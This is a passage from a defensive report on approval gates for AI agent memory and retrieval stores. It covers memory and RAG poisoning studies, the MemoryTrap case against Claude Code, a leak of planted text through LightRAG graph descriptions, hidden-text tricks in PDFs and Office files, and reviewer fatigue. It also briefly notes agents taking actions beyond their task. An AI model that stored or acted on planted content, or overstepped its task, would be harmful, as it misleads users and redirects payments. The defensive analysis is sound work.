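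Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the attack success rate on later questions was 76.8%. The shopping agent had a simple gate that saved a record only if the user was satisfied with the result, but it still saved more than 96% of the planted records. The attacker was the user, so the gate let attackers approve their own records.

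Those figures depend partly on how few sound records the memory held. The medical agent started with four and the others with none, although Dong and colleagues mixed ordinary users' questions with the attacker's. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) called these conditions idealised in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* and repeated the attack on a medical agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory held six sound records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%.

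A well-filled memory can still be vulnerable, despite the second result. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their agent matched questions by counting the character changes between them, which favours honest records containing the same patient number. Dong and colleagues, whose agents matched questions by comparing vectors, had also varied the number of ordinary questions. Raising it from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success from 69% to 31% on one set of medical records, but only from 96% to 89% on another and from 99% to 98% in the shop. Honest records seem to help most when they closely resemble the question the victim will ask.

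In the test where no planted records changed an answer, the Llama agent still stored nearly all of them. When Sunil and colleagues had it retrieve ten records for each question instead of three, the attack succeeded 27% of the time. A company that tests only the answers could therefore conclude that its memory is clean, and the planted records could start to alter answers months later, when the company changes a retrieval setting.

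Giving each user a separate memory stops this attack from crossing between users, unless the attacker takes over someone's account.

### One note in every project

Even in a memory with only one user, a bad note can affect work far beyond the task in which the agent saved it. Researchers at Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that the assistant gave the user insecure guidance. The compromise persisted in every project and session, even after the computer restarted. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, calls the case MemoryTrap and says it began in a routine developer workflow. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing the capability from the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request.

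In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco says that a poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a job. He recommends governing memory as strictly as passwords and identities, with a recorded origin, an expiry date and explicit authorisation. All the public detail comes from Cisco staff describing their own demonstration. Still, the case is a good reason for approvals to specify where a note may be used, since a reviewer who accepts a note about one project's test server has not agreed to have it loaded into the payroll project.

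### How a summary loses its source

Suppose a store labels every entry with its source. An agent reads twelve internal emails and one web page, then condenses them into a paragraph that includes a forger's account number. The software saves the paragraph as an "agent summary", which is accurate but doesn't show that the number came from the web page. The number will enter memory unreviewed if the gate admits the agent's own notes without review.

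Asking the model to track sources only partly solves this. Dash and colleagues note that prompts for condensing a conversation typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted material, and that a model can't reliably identify a statement's source once several sources share the prompt. Repetition worsens the problem because the model treats a repeated claim as important and is more likely to keep it. Habler calls this mixing of sources "trust laundering".

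Ordinary software can keep the label instead, by recording what went into the summary and giving the result the lowest trust level among its inputs. This is safe but expensive. If a share $q$ of entries is untrusted and a summary draws on $n$ entries at random, the chance that it includes at least one untrusted entry is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 2% of entries are untrusted and each summary draws on 50 entries at random, about 64% of summaries would include at least one untrusted entry. Most summaries would then need review, even though nearly all of their material was sound.

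A company could reduce this drawback by having the agent summarise approved and unapproved material separately. *MemLineage* (2026) instead tracks whether a memory derives from untrusted sources and blocks sensitive actions that rely on such memories, while still letting the agent recall them. The assistant could then tell a clerk that a web page lists a new account for the supplier, but it could not send a payment to that account.

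### A filter that missed the graph

Some software writes derived text as soon as a document enters the index, before anyone asks a question. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, found that a filter that checks documents only at retrieval can miss that text. The thesis tested an assistant that answers from the UK government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting building regulations.

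The assistant ran on LightRAG, an open-source RAG system that stores ordinary chunks and also builds a graph. A language model extracts entities (such as a type of stair) and the relations between them from each chunk, and writes descriptions of both. LightRAG merges descriptions of the same thing from different documents. When a user asks a question, LightRAG puts the relevant descriptions into the prompt beside the chunks. The test index had 850 chunks, about 12,000 entities and about 23,000 relations.

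The thesis used 150 questions, most of which ask for a specific value such as a minimum stair width. The planted passages gave wrong values. With five passages per question, an attack aimed at the text search made the answer give the wrong value and omit the right one for 33 questions. An attack aimed at the graph did so for 22.

The thesis then tested three defences against the graph attack. The retrieval filter relied on a manifest, a list of approved files that records each file's name, source and content hash (a fingerprint computed from the file). The filter gave each chunk a trust score,

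$$S_{\text{trust}} = w_1 S_{\text{source}} + w_2 S_{\text{hash}} - w_3 S_{\text{new}},$$

where $S_{\text{source}}$ is 1 if the chunk's file is on the manifest, $S_{\text{hash}}$ is 1 if the file's hash matches, and $S_{\text{new}}$ is 1 if the chunk can't be traced to the manifest. Each is 0 otherwise, and the $w$'s are fixed weights. Approved chunks scored 2 and planted ones −1, which was low enough to keep the planted chunks out of the prompt. The second defence compared numbers in the graph with a table of official values. The third checked each sentence of an answer against the cited evidence and withheld answers that it couldn't confirm.

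| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Refused, targeted questions (%) | Correct, targeted questions (%) | Correct, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 42 | 90 |
| Retrieval filter | 2 | 0 | 86 | 92 |
| Graph check | 17 | 0 | 45 | 87 |
| Answer check | 5 | 72 | 5 | 15 |
| Retrieval filter and answer check | 0 | 77 | 19 | 32 |

The answer check reduced the attack's success mainly by refusing to answer, and it made the assistant nearly useless for honest questions. The graph check made little difference. The retrieval filter worked much better. On an index with no planted text, one version of the filter lost no accuracy, while another lost 32 points. That loss came from an extra test that penalised chunks found by only one of several search routes. The manifest can't have caused it, because every approved chunk gets the same trust score.

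The thesis also tested an out-of-date manifest by adding a genuine 2026 amendment to the index, leaving it off the manifest and asking the assistant 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the manifest and 3 when it was not in the index, which suggests that the filter did not keep the amendment out.

For 16 of those questions, the amendment had wording distinctive enough to recognise in the prompt. That wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16, and never in the chunks. The filter had removed the amendment's text, but the model still received its content through the graph descriptions.

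This helped the assistant answer correctly, but planted passages can take the same route. With the retrieval filter on, 5 of 216 attempts on the targeted questions still succeeded, and none of those answers cited a planted chunk. The thesis examined the full prompts for two such successes in a later run, and both contained the planted claim in the graph descriptions. A merged description doesn't record which documents it came from, so the filter can't check it against the manifest.

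The thesis therefore recommends enforcing admission before indexing, through an authenticated and logged process, and treating the right to add documents as a privileged role. Under this rule, a graph-based store can safely prepare a pending document's chunks and vectors before approval, because each one can carry its own status. But it must not use the document to build the shared graph until the document is approved, because the resulting descriptions may mix approved and unapproved text.

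The result of 14 out of 16 comes from a small sample, and the thesis tests one system and one answering model, with questions written by its author. But the leak follows from how LightRAG builds its index, so other systems that merge documents at indexing probably have it too. Removing the graph would close this route but would not stop poisoning. In a separate run that searched only the chunks, with no defence, planted passages lowered accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%.

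### Approving an exact version

The text at a web address can change after a reviewer approves it. If a company approves a supplier's payment page on Monday and the crawler fetches it again on Thursday, an account number that no reviewer has seen may enter memory. The same can happen within minutes if the reviewer reads the page in a browser and the crawler then fetches its own copy.

Carlini and colleagues described this problem for training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Large image datasets often consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The person who compiled the list may have checked the images at the time, but domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that \$60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They also described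 how an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, so that the false text stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later.

Their remedy for the changing images was to publish a hash with each address. A hash function such as SHA-256, which the building-regulations thesis used, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A gate can use this in four steps:

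1. The crawler fetches the page once and saves a copy.
2. The reviewer reads that copy, not the live page.
3. On approval, the system records the copy's hash and indexes the same copy.
4. After each later fetch, the system computes the hash again and sends the page back to pending if the hash has changed.

A list of approved hashes also keeps out a notice with a few changed words, which a list of revoked hashes would let through. This works only if a matching hash is required. Under the trust formula in He's thesis, an altered file with an approved name would lose the points for its hash but keep those for its name, so it might still reach the prompt. The thesis did not test this, because its attackers could only add documents.

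Strict matching also produces false alarms. A page with a visitor counter has a new hash after every visit, even if the payment details never change. The system can instead hash the extracted text, after removing menus and dates. But the reviewer must then read that extracted text, because the model will receive it and it may include words that the live page hides from human readers.

For most documents, the old version can stay in use while the new one waits for review, and the reviewer needs to see only what has changed. Payment details are harder, because the old account may be closed and the new one may belong to a forger. The assistant could tell the clerk that the details are under review and refer them to someone who can phone the supplier.

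An approved version may also need a start date. The building-regulations thesis tested its assistant on amendments that the government had published but would not take effect for another 18 days. With each of two larger indexes that contained the amendments, one of five scored answers presented a future rule as current. A hash check would not have prevented this error, because the document was genuine and unaltered.

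Agents can also change approved content. Hermes revises its saved skills after using them. Dash and colleagues warn that it treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions can build on a planted step. If a reviewer approves a skill for paying invoices and the agent rewrites it after the next payment, the approval no longer covers what the agent will run. The company can prevent the agent from revising approved skills or send each revision through the gate.

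## Who approves, and what can a human reviewer detect?

Every document or note that a gate holds back needs an approver. For the forged bank notice, a company could choose among at least seven:

| Approver | What they know | What they can properly decide | What may lead them astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document's owner, here the supplier-records team | What the notice would replace | Whether this is the version in force | They want their own documents published |
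| A subject expert, such as a payments accountant | What is plausible and where to check it | Whether the content is correct | Reviewing interrupts their main job |
| A knowledge manager | What the store already holds | Whether the item belongs there | Their manager wants a full, current library |
| The security team | What attacks look like | Whether the file is safe to process | They get blamed for attacks, but rarely for missing documents |
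| The end user, asked to confirm a memory | What they said and what they prefer | Their own preferences | They want to get on with their task |
| A program | Its rules and the data it can reach | Whether the item meets a fixed condition | It repeats a bad rule every time |
| A second model | General knowledge and the text in front of it | Whatever the company delegates to it | Planted text can influence it too |

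No approver can judge safety, truth, authority and relevance equally well. A security analyst may establish that the notice contains no hidden instructions but not know which bank the supplier uses. The end user can easily judge a preference such as "always respond formally", but is a poor judge of an account number that the assistant found in an email. A program that can look up the supplier register can do better than either, although many programs that screen documents look only for signs of attack. According to Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*, OWASP released an open-source program called Agent Memory Guard in June 2026 to defend agents' memories while the agents run.

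For payment details, the company should name one approver who has to check the account number, so that a security scan can't count as approval of the content. Simple documents such as a canteen menu don't need a long chain of approvals.

### Why the submitter should not approve

The clerk who uploads the forged notice already believes it. If the same clerk also approves it, the gate only asks a deceived person the same question twice. A second person helps to the extent that they check something the first person did not:

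$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{submitter misses}) \times P(\text{approver misses} \mid \text{submitter missed}).$$

Suppose a clerk and an approver each miss a fifth of forgeries. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of forgeries get past both. But if the approver assumes that the clerk has phoned the supplier, the approver misses almost every forgery the clerk misses, and nearly 20% get past both, about as many as would get past one person.

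Requiring two people to approve a document also helps when an attacker has stolen a password, because one account is no longer enough to approve it. It doesn't help if the attacker can create a second account, or if the approver checks a notice by phoning the number printed on it.

Agents need the same separation. The shopping agent lacked it, which let Dong and colleagues' attackers approve their own records. *Memory security best practices*, by the agent-memory software maker Zep, describes a label, such as "review_state: approved", that developers can attach to an entry. Zep copies the label to the facts and summaries it derives from the entry, and an application can refuse to act on anything without it. But the customer's software writes the label, so Zep tells developers to set security labels in application code and not accept them from the model. Otherwise an agent that treated the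 forged notice as genuine could save it as already approved.

### What official guidance asks for

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* gives the most specific instructions. It recommends checking an entry's format, then scanning it for injected instructions and forbidden topics, then checking whether it fits the agent's current task. Software blocks and logs clearly harmful entries. Ambiguous ones go into quarantine for human review, with a record of the agent, session, time and source. The advice also covers tool results, messages between agents and agents' summaries of their own memories, and it recommends limiting which roles can write to memory.

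Under this design, a person sees only the documents that the software found suspicious. A forged notice that was in the right format, contained no instructions and was clearly related to supplier payments would probably go straight into memory. If it reached the quarantine queue, the four recorded details would help a reviewer trace it but would not show whether the account number was right.

OWASP covers this threat in entry ASI06 of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Security companies disagree about when the entry calls for human review. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists it for "high-risk recalls", when an agent retrieves a memory to use it. Zealynx describes human review of memory writes that influence high-stakes decisions. A reviewer at recall knows what the memory will be used for, such as a payment, but has little time because someone is waiting for the answer. Reviewing at the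 write allows more time, but the reviewer must guess how the memory will be used.

NIST, the US standards agency, hosts slides from *Agentic Security*, a January 2026 talk by Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of the OWASP list. The slides present one expert's work, so a company can't cite them as a NIST requirement for reviewing memory.

### Reviewing changes in Anthropic's agent memory

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, lets developers review only one kind of memory change before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a research preview in which Claude reorganises an agent's memory. A "dream" reads an existing store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store without altering the original. A developer can inspect the new store, then either attach it to future sessions or delete it. Developers can also skip this review and let dreaming update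 memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

Agents, by contrast, write their everyday notes to their stores as they work. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session produced each memory, and ways to restore earlier versions and redact content from the history. These help after a bad note has entered the store. A company can prevent such notes in a shared store by making it read-only for agents.

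A developer reviewing a dream also has to know what to look for. Dreaming merges duplicates and replaces contradicted entries with "the latest value", so if the forged account number arrived after the genuine one, the dream might keep only the forgery. The new store would then show no sign of a conflict, and the developer would have to compare it with the old store to notice the change. The developer probably wouldn't know which bank the supplier uses either.

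### Can people recognise a planted passage?

No published study seems to have tested how many poisoned documents people catch when they review a mixture of genuine and poisoned ones without being told which are which. Researchers have used human judges mostly to check their automated scoring, which is an easier task.

For *ToxicRAG*, Lu and colleagues had three researchers label 300 test cases. For each case, the researchers saw the system's answers before and after the attack, along with the answer the attacker wanted. They judged whether the attack had worked, not whether a document looked false. In *FORGE* (2026), a study of attacks on AI research agents, two people judged whether 300 claims showed the influence of planted narratives, and a third settled disagreements. The final human labels matched the automatic ones in 284 cases, or 94.7%. This is good support for the scoring program,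 but it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would detect a planted narrative in an unfamiliar document.

Even short answers can be difficult to judge. Dahal and Xiong ran a blinded audit of 100 answers from RAG systems. Of the 98 usable cases, 30 ended with an "uncertain" label on whether the answer supported the correct reference answer. In the other 68, the human and the model judge agreed 50 times, which is only moderately better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.40).

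Researchers sometimes use a language model instead of people to measure how suspicious a planted document looks. *MIRAGE* (2025), a poisoning study, had a model rank documents by suspicion and told it to look for garbled text, awkward insertions and strange instructions, none of which appear in a competent forgery. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) produced its false passages by asking a model for a confident, Wikipedia-like explanation that differed subtly from the truth, a request anyone can make.

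Bayes' rule shows why careful reading may not help. The odds that a notice is forged, once somebody has read it, are

$$\frac{P(\text{forged} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{forged})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{forged})}{P(\text{genuine})}.$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much more typical the text is of a forgery than of a genuine notice. Bad spelling or a threatening deadline would raise it. But if the forger copies a real notice and changes only the digits of the account number, the fraction is about 1, so a reviewer who started with odds of one in a thousand that the notice was forged will have about the same odds after reading it, however long they spend.

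To judge whether a notice is genuine, a reviewer needs evidence from outside it, such as a call to the supplier or a register that the forger can't edit. A second notice in the same folder isn't independent evidence, because the forger may have written both. Experts sometimes know enough to check a claim from memory, as most readers would if told that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI, but few people remember a supplier's account number.

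### The page and the extracted text

Phoning the supplier can also fail if the reviewer and the assistant aren't reading the same text. The reviewer sees the page as a PDF viewer or Word displays it, while the assistant usually receives text from an extractor, a program that pulls characters out of the file.

A PDF can contain replacement text for part of a page, a feature meant for accessibility. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) gives an example in which the page displays "SAFE" and some extractors return "FRAUD". A forger could use the same feature to display a supplier's genuine account number and pass a different one to the assistant. The reviewer would phone the supplier, who would confirm the number on the page, but the assistant would then quote the forger's number.

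Liu and Ming built 25 such mismatches and tested them on 16 PDF-processing setups. Each mismatch worked on at least one setup. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. Several of the mismatches involve no hidden text, so a filter that removes invisible words would not stop them.

Web pages and Office files have similar problems. HTML comments, which browsers don't display, can remain in the raw text that a model receives, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) compared the output of ten common extractors with what Office displays. Li found 19 places in a file where at least one extractor picked up text that a reader can't see, and 12 where at least one dropped visible text. Extractors can also change the meaning of visible content. An Excel cell may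 store 1,000,000 but display \$1,000 because its format shows thousands, and six of the seven spreadsheet extractors passed on the larger number.

Li then tested five crafted files on four chat assistants and four coding agents, running each file ten times on each system. In 64% of the 400 trials, the system adopted the attacker's reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The number format misled seven of the eight systems in at least nine of ten trials. The percentage is rough because there were so few files, but a second experiment isolated the cause by giving three models either the misleading extraction or a clean one. Every answer followed the text supplied.

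The best-known study of this problem in RAG, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), tests document loaders, the programs that read files into the store. Its toolkit, PhantomText, has 19 ways to tamper with Word, HTML and PDF files. Content injection adds text that people can't see, for example in letters of zero size or transparent ink. Content obfuscation keeps the loader from correctly reading text that people can see. For example, according to its documentation, the toolkit can insert invisible characters into a visible phone number or email address. Across 357 scenarios with five popular loaders, the attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time. Castagnaro and colleagues also report high success rates against six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants. Because the tests used deliberate attacks, the 74.4% does not estimate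 how many ordinary files would mislead a reviewer.

Reviewers should see the extracted text beside the original page. Li's test files include a pump manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi, and some extractors drop it. A reviewer who read only the extracted text would not know that a limit was missing. Reviewers must also see the same text that the system indexes, since another extractor may produce a different version. If the company later reprocesses its files with a different extractor, any document whose text has changed needs another review.

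Software can point out differences between a document's extracted text and what a reviewer sees on the page. *PhantomLint* (2025) compares the extracted text with what optical character recognition reads from an image of the page, and took about 44 seconds per document on 119 real files. Li's tool, Prism, uses the file itself to work out most of what Word or Excel would display, which takes about half a millisecond. Layouts that it has to render take about 12 seconds. Prism flagged 5 of 193 ordinary files, and some of those 5 did contain text outside the visible page.

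Refusing every file with hidden content would be much worse, because many real documents contain some. In one sample, Li found hidden text in 7% of Word files and speaker notes in 71% of presentations.

### Approval by habit

A reviewer can have the right evidence on the screen and still click "approve" without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Most measurements of this are of people approving an AI agent's requests to run a command or change a file, rather than people reviewing documents.

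Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The article also describes a more informative controlled experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

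Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Still, these results suggest that a confirmation button is unlikely to stop most bad requests.

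Showing fewer prompts didn't fix this in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for an agent, including rules telling it to ask them first. Under this design, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of which participants had approved when asked. They saw fewer prompts about such actions than participants under the other designs, but approved more of the actions. The comparison is imperfect because these participants saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

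Human review can fail because the approval prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for them to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a request to approve "Supplier notice v2.docx" would give a reviewer little information about what the document contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts with no context leave users "essentially guessing", and that most commercial products show a bare command.

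Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. So a long record of approvals isn't good evidence that a reviewer trusts a source, and a gate that learns from past approvals may be relying on ones that reviewers gave without reading what they approved.

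These findings apply best to an end user whose assistant asks "Save this to memory?" in the middle of a task, and less well to a payments accountant whose job includes reviewing notices and who has time to make a call. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment had one advantage over the accountant, because the danger was visible in the command itself, whereas a well-forged notice doesn't look dangerous.

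Document review also invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. Researchers have studied it for decades in pilots and doctors. The permission experiments don't isolate it, so they can't show how much an automated verdict would sway a document reviewer. For example, the gate might display "No threats found" beside the forged notice. The message is accurate because the file contains no instructions or malicious code, but a busy reviewer may take it to mean that the account number is correct.

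### Fewer items, with evidence attached

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes a whole piece of work in words, and the user usually has an opinion about it. The 39% measures disagreement rather than accuracy, since someone may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else. Still, the gap between the two rates suggests that people read more carefully when a request is substantial and they understand it.

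An expert who reviews a few important documents might therefore do much better than Anthropic's testers. The accountant's screen could show the page and its extracted text, the old and new account numbers, how the notice arrived, and the supplier's phone number from the company's own register. Before approving, the accountant would have to record whom they called and what that person confirmed. They would then be checking whether the supplier has confirmed the new account number, which a phone call can usually settle, rather than judging whether the notice looks genuine.

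Nobody seems to have tested this kind of review against planted forgeries, and a tired accountant could write "called supplier" without calling. For the few facts where one mistake is very expensive, the company can avoid relying on the review. Zep advises applications to take sensitive values from an authenticated system of record instead of copying them from memory. If the assistant looked up the account number in the supplier register every time, a forged notice that got past the accountant could not redirect a payment unless someone also changed the register.

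## Can manual review keep up with the volume?

People can keep up with a small policy library that changes a few times a week, but not with a crawled collection of a million web pages or with agents that write notes to memory all day. Full review of a company-wide document feed is possible if the company will pay for a team of reviewers. Whether manual review can keep up depends on how many items arrive and how long each one takes to review. Companies rarely publish either figure for their own assistants, so estimates have to rely mostly on assumptions.

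### The staffing sum

Assume that a company adds 2,000 documents a day to its assistant's store, that a reviewer spends three minutes on each, and that a reviewer has six productive hours a day. The reviews take 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, every day. The number of reviewers is

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 3 \text{ minutes}}{6 \times 60 \text{ minutes}} \approx 16.7,$$

so the company needs 17.

Three minutes per document is probably too low an estimate. A reviewer can skim a short notice in that time, but can hardly look up a supplier's phone number, call and wait for someone to answer. At ten minutes per document, the company needs 56 reviewers.

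Thorough fact-checking can take even longer. Wiki Education, which runs programmes for new Wikipedia writers, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that it ran 3,078 new articles through an AI detector. The detector flagged 178, and about half the staff spent a month in summer 2025 reviewing them. Wiki Education doesn't give the hours, but even one person working six hours a day for 20 days would have averaged about 40 minutes an article.

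The company would also have to review the documents already in the store when it introduces the gate. At three minutes each, a backlog of one million would take 50,000 hours, or about 33 years for one reviewer. The team of 17 has 102 hours a day and needs 100 of them for new documents, so clearing the backlog in the two spare hours would take 25,000 working days, or about a century. The company would have to hire a second team, admit the old documents unread, or keep each one out of search until somebody asks for it.

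### Why the wait grows so steeply

A team that is busy 98% of the time looks efficient, but its queue is fragile. Utilisation, written $\rho$, is the arrival rate divided by review capacity. In the simplest queue, one reviewer takes documents in the order they arrive, the documents arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average $s$. The mean wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s.$$

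The denominator is the spare capacity. When utilisation rises from 90% to 99%, spare capacity falls from 10% to 1%, and the wait grows about elevenfold. Queues form because documents sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer can clear the backlog only when not busy with new arrivals. At the table's assumed three minutes per review, the reviewer can handle 20 documents an hour.

| Utilisation | Mean wait before review | Time to work off ten extra documents |
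|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 5 hours |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 10 hours |
| 99% | About 5 hours | 50 hours |

When utilisation exceeds 100%, the queue grows for as long as the higher rate lasts, so there is no stable average wait. A reviewer who can finish 20 documents an hour receives 19 at 95% utilisation. If submissions rise by 10%, 20.9 arrive each hour and the queue grows by 0.9 documents an hour. After 20 six-hour days, about 108 documents are waiting, and a new one waits more than five working hours. After 40 days, both figures double.

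Real queues differ from this model in both directions. A team that shares one queue does better than a lone reviewer, because nobody sits idle while a document waits. Under the same assumptions, 17 reviewers at 98% utilisation would have a mean wait of only about eight minutes. But uneven arrivals make things worse. A common approximation multiplies the single reviewer's wait by

$$\frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2},$$

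where $c_a$ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and $c_s$ is the same ratio for review times. Both equal 1 in the simplest queue. If people upload documents in batches and $c_a^2$ rises to 5, the wait triples, so the 27 minutes at 90% become 81.

Sharing a queue also doesn't help once the team is overloaded. If one of the 17 reviewers is ill, capacity drops to 96 hours and the backlog grows by 80 documents a day. With 20 reviewers, utilisation would be 83%, and the team could still keep up with two people absent or 10% more documents. So the staffing calculation gives a minimum, and a company that hires exactly that many people should expect a backlog.

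### Filling the queue on purpose

An attacker can exploit the lack of spare capacity without getting a single document approved. The team of 17 has two spare hours a day, enough to review 40 extra documents. If someone uses a language model to write 1,000 plausible supplier notices and submits them all, reviewing them will take 50 hours, and the team will need 25 working days to catch up.

If the gate blocks every unreviewed document, a flood of junk documents is an attack on availability. Genuine documents wait behind the junk, and the assistant keeps answering from old ones. Xu and colleagues measured a 6.3-second delay for clean items under backlog, about ten times the 0.62-second delay when the verifier kept up.

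If the gate lets unreviewed items through, genuine documents appear on time, but so does a forged bank notice hidden among the 1,000. The flood also delays review of the notice, which helps the forger. Removing items that are still unreviewed after a deadline limits how long the notice stays available, but it also removes sound documents that no one has read.

A blocking queue can also stall without an attack. Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia, lets readers suggest changes through a form, and a model is supposed to review each one. According to Lawfare, the site appears to have stopped processing suggestions and updating articles on 24 April 2026, and more than three months later no entry seemed to have changed. Nobody approved anything false in that time, but readers who spotted an error had no way to get it corrected.

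A company can limit the delays caused by a flood of documents by giving each source a daily quota, or by having reviewers take one document from each source in turn. An account that sends too many documents then mostly delays its own. An attacker with 100 accounts can get around both measures, so the company also has to control who can open an account.

It also helps if reviewers can refuse obvious junk quickly. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that Wikipedia's editors gave administrators the power to delete an AI-generated article quickly if it meets certain criteria. The argument was that editors must be able to delete bogus articles as fast as people can now generate them. This works for clumsy articles, but reviewers have no quick reason to refuse a competent forgery.

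Reviewers under pressure may also read less, which hides the overload. If they cut each review from three minutes to two, capacity rises by half and the queue soon disappears. A manager who watches only the queue's length would see an improvement. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and tired document reviewers may well behave the same way.

### Seventeen Wikipedias that reviewed edits first

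Wikipedia is the best-documented case of people reviewing text before the public sees it. Most editions publish every edit immediately and let volunteers undo the bad ones. But 24 language editions installed Flagged Revisions (FlaggedRevs), software that shows readers the last approved version of an article instead of the newest one.

In a typical setup, edits by trusted users appear immediately. The software holds back edits by new users and people without accounts until a volunteer with review rights approves, undoes, or corrects and publishes them. On German Wikipedia, an editor becomes trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with a comment.

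Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied the 17 editions with usable records, including German, Russian, Arabic and Finnish. They counted each edition's monthly edits for a year before and a year after it switched the software on. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to each period and tests whether the level or the slope changes at that point. Because the editions differ greatly in size, they measured each one in units of its own standard deviation.

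Tran and colleagues counted an edit as bad if another editor later undid it. The number of bad edits visible to readers fell by 1.78 standard deviations among people without accounts, by 1.76 among newly registered users making their first edits, and by 1.27 overall. This mostly confirms that the software works, since hiding edits until review also hides the bad ones unless reviewers approve them.

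The study is more informative about side effects. Many Wikipedians had feared that a delay would drive newcomers away, while others hoped that people would write more carefully if they knew a reviewer would check their edits. Newcomers became slightly less likely to return, by about 2% in the example Tran and colleagues give. The share of edits that editors undid did not change significantly in any group.

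People without accounts made 0.63 standard deviations fewer edits after the switch. This drop is significant even after correcting for multiple tests, because its p-value of 0.003 is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625 that Tran and colleagues use, although they write that it is not significant. The switch probably did discourage these people from editing.

The study has no comparison group of editions without the software, but the 17 editions switched at different times, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the pattern. The team estimated that it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed moderate harm.

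Switching the software on also created a backlog, because it sent untrusted users' earlier edits to review, however old they were. The number of edits that reviewers undid jumped that month. A company that adds a review gate to an existing document store should expect the same jump.

### How long Wikipedia's reviewers take

Delays vary far more between Wikipedia editions than the averaged results suggest. When Tran and colleagues wrote, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia used the same software but had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days.

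German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) gives newer figures for edits by people who were not logged in, as of 29 June 2024:

| Measure | Wait for review |
|---|---|
| Median | 29 minutes |
| Three quarters reviewed within | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% reviewed within | 15 hours 23 minutes |
| 95% reviewed within | 3 days 15 hours |
| Mean | 26 hours 42 minutes |

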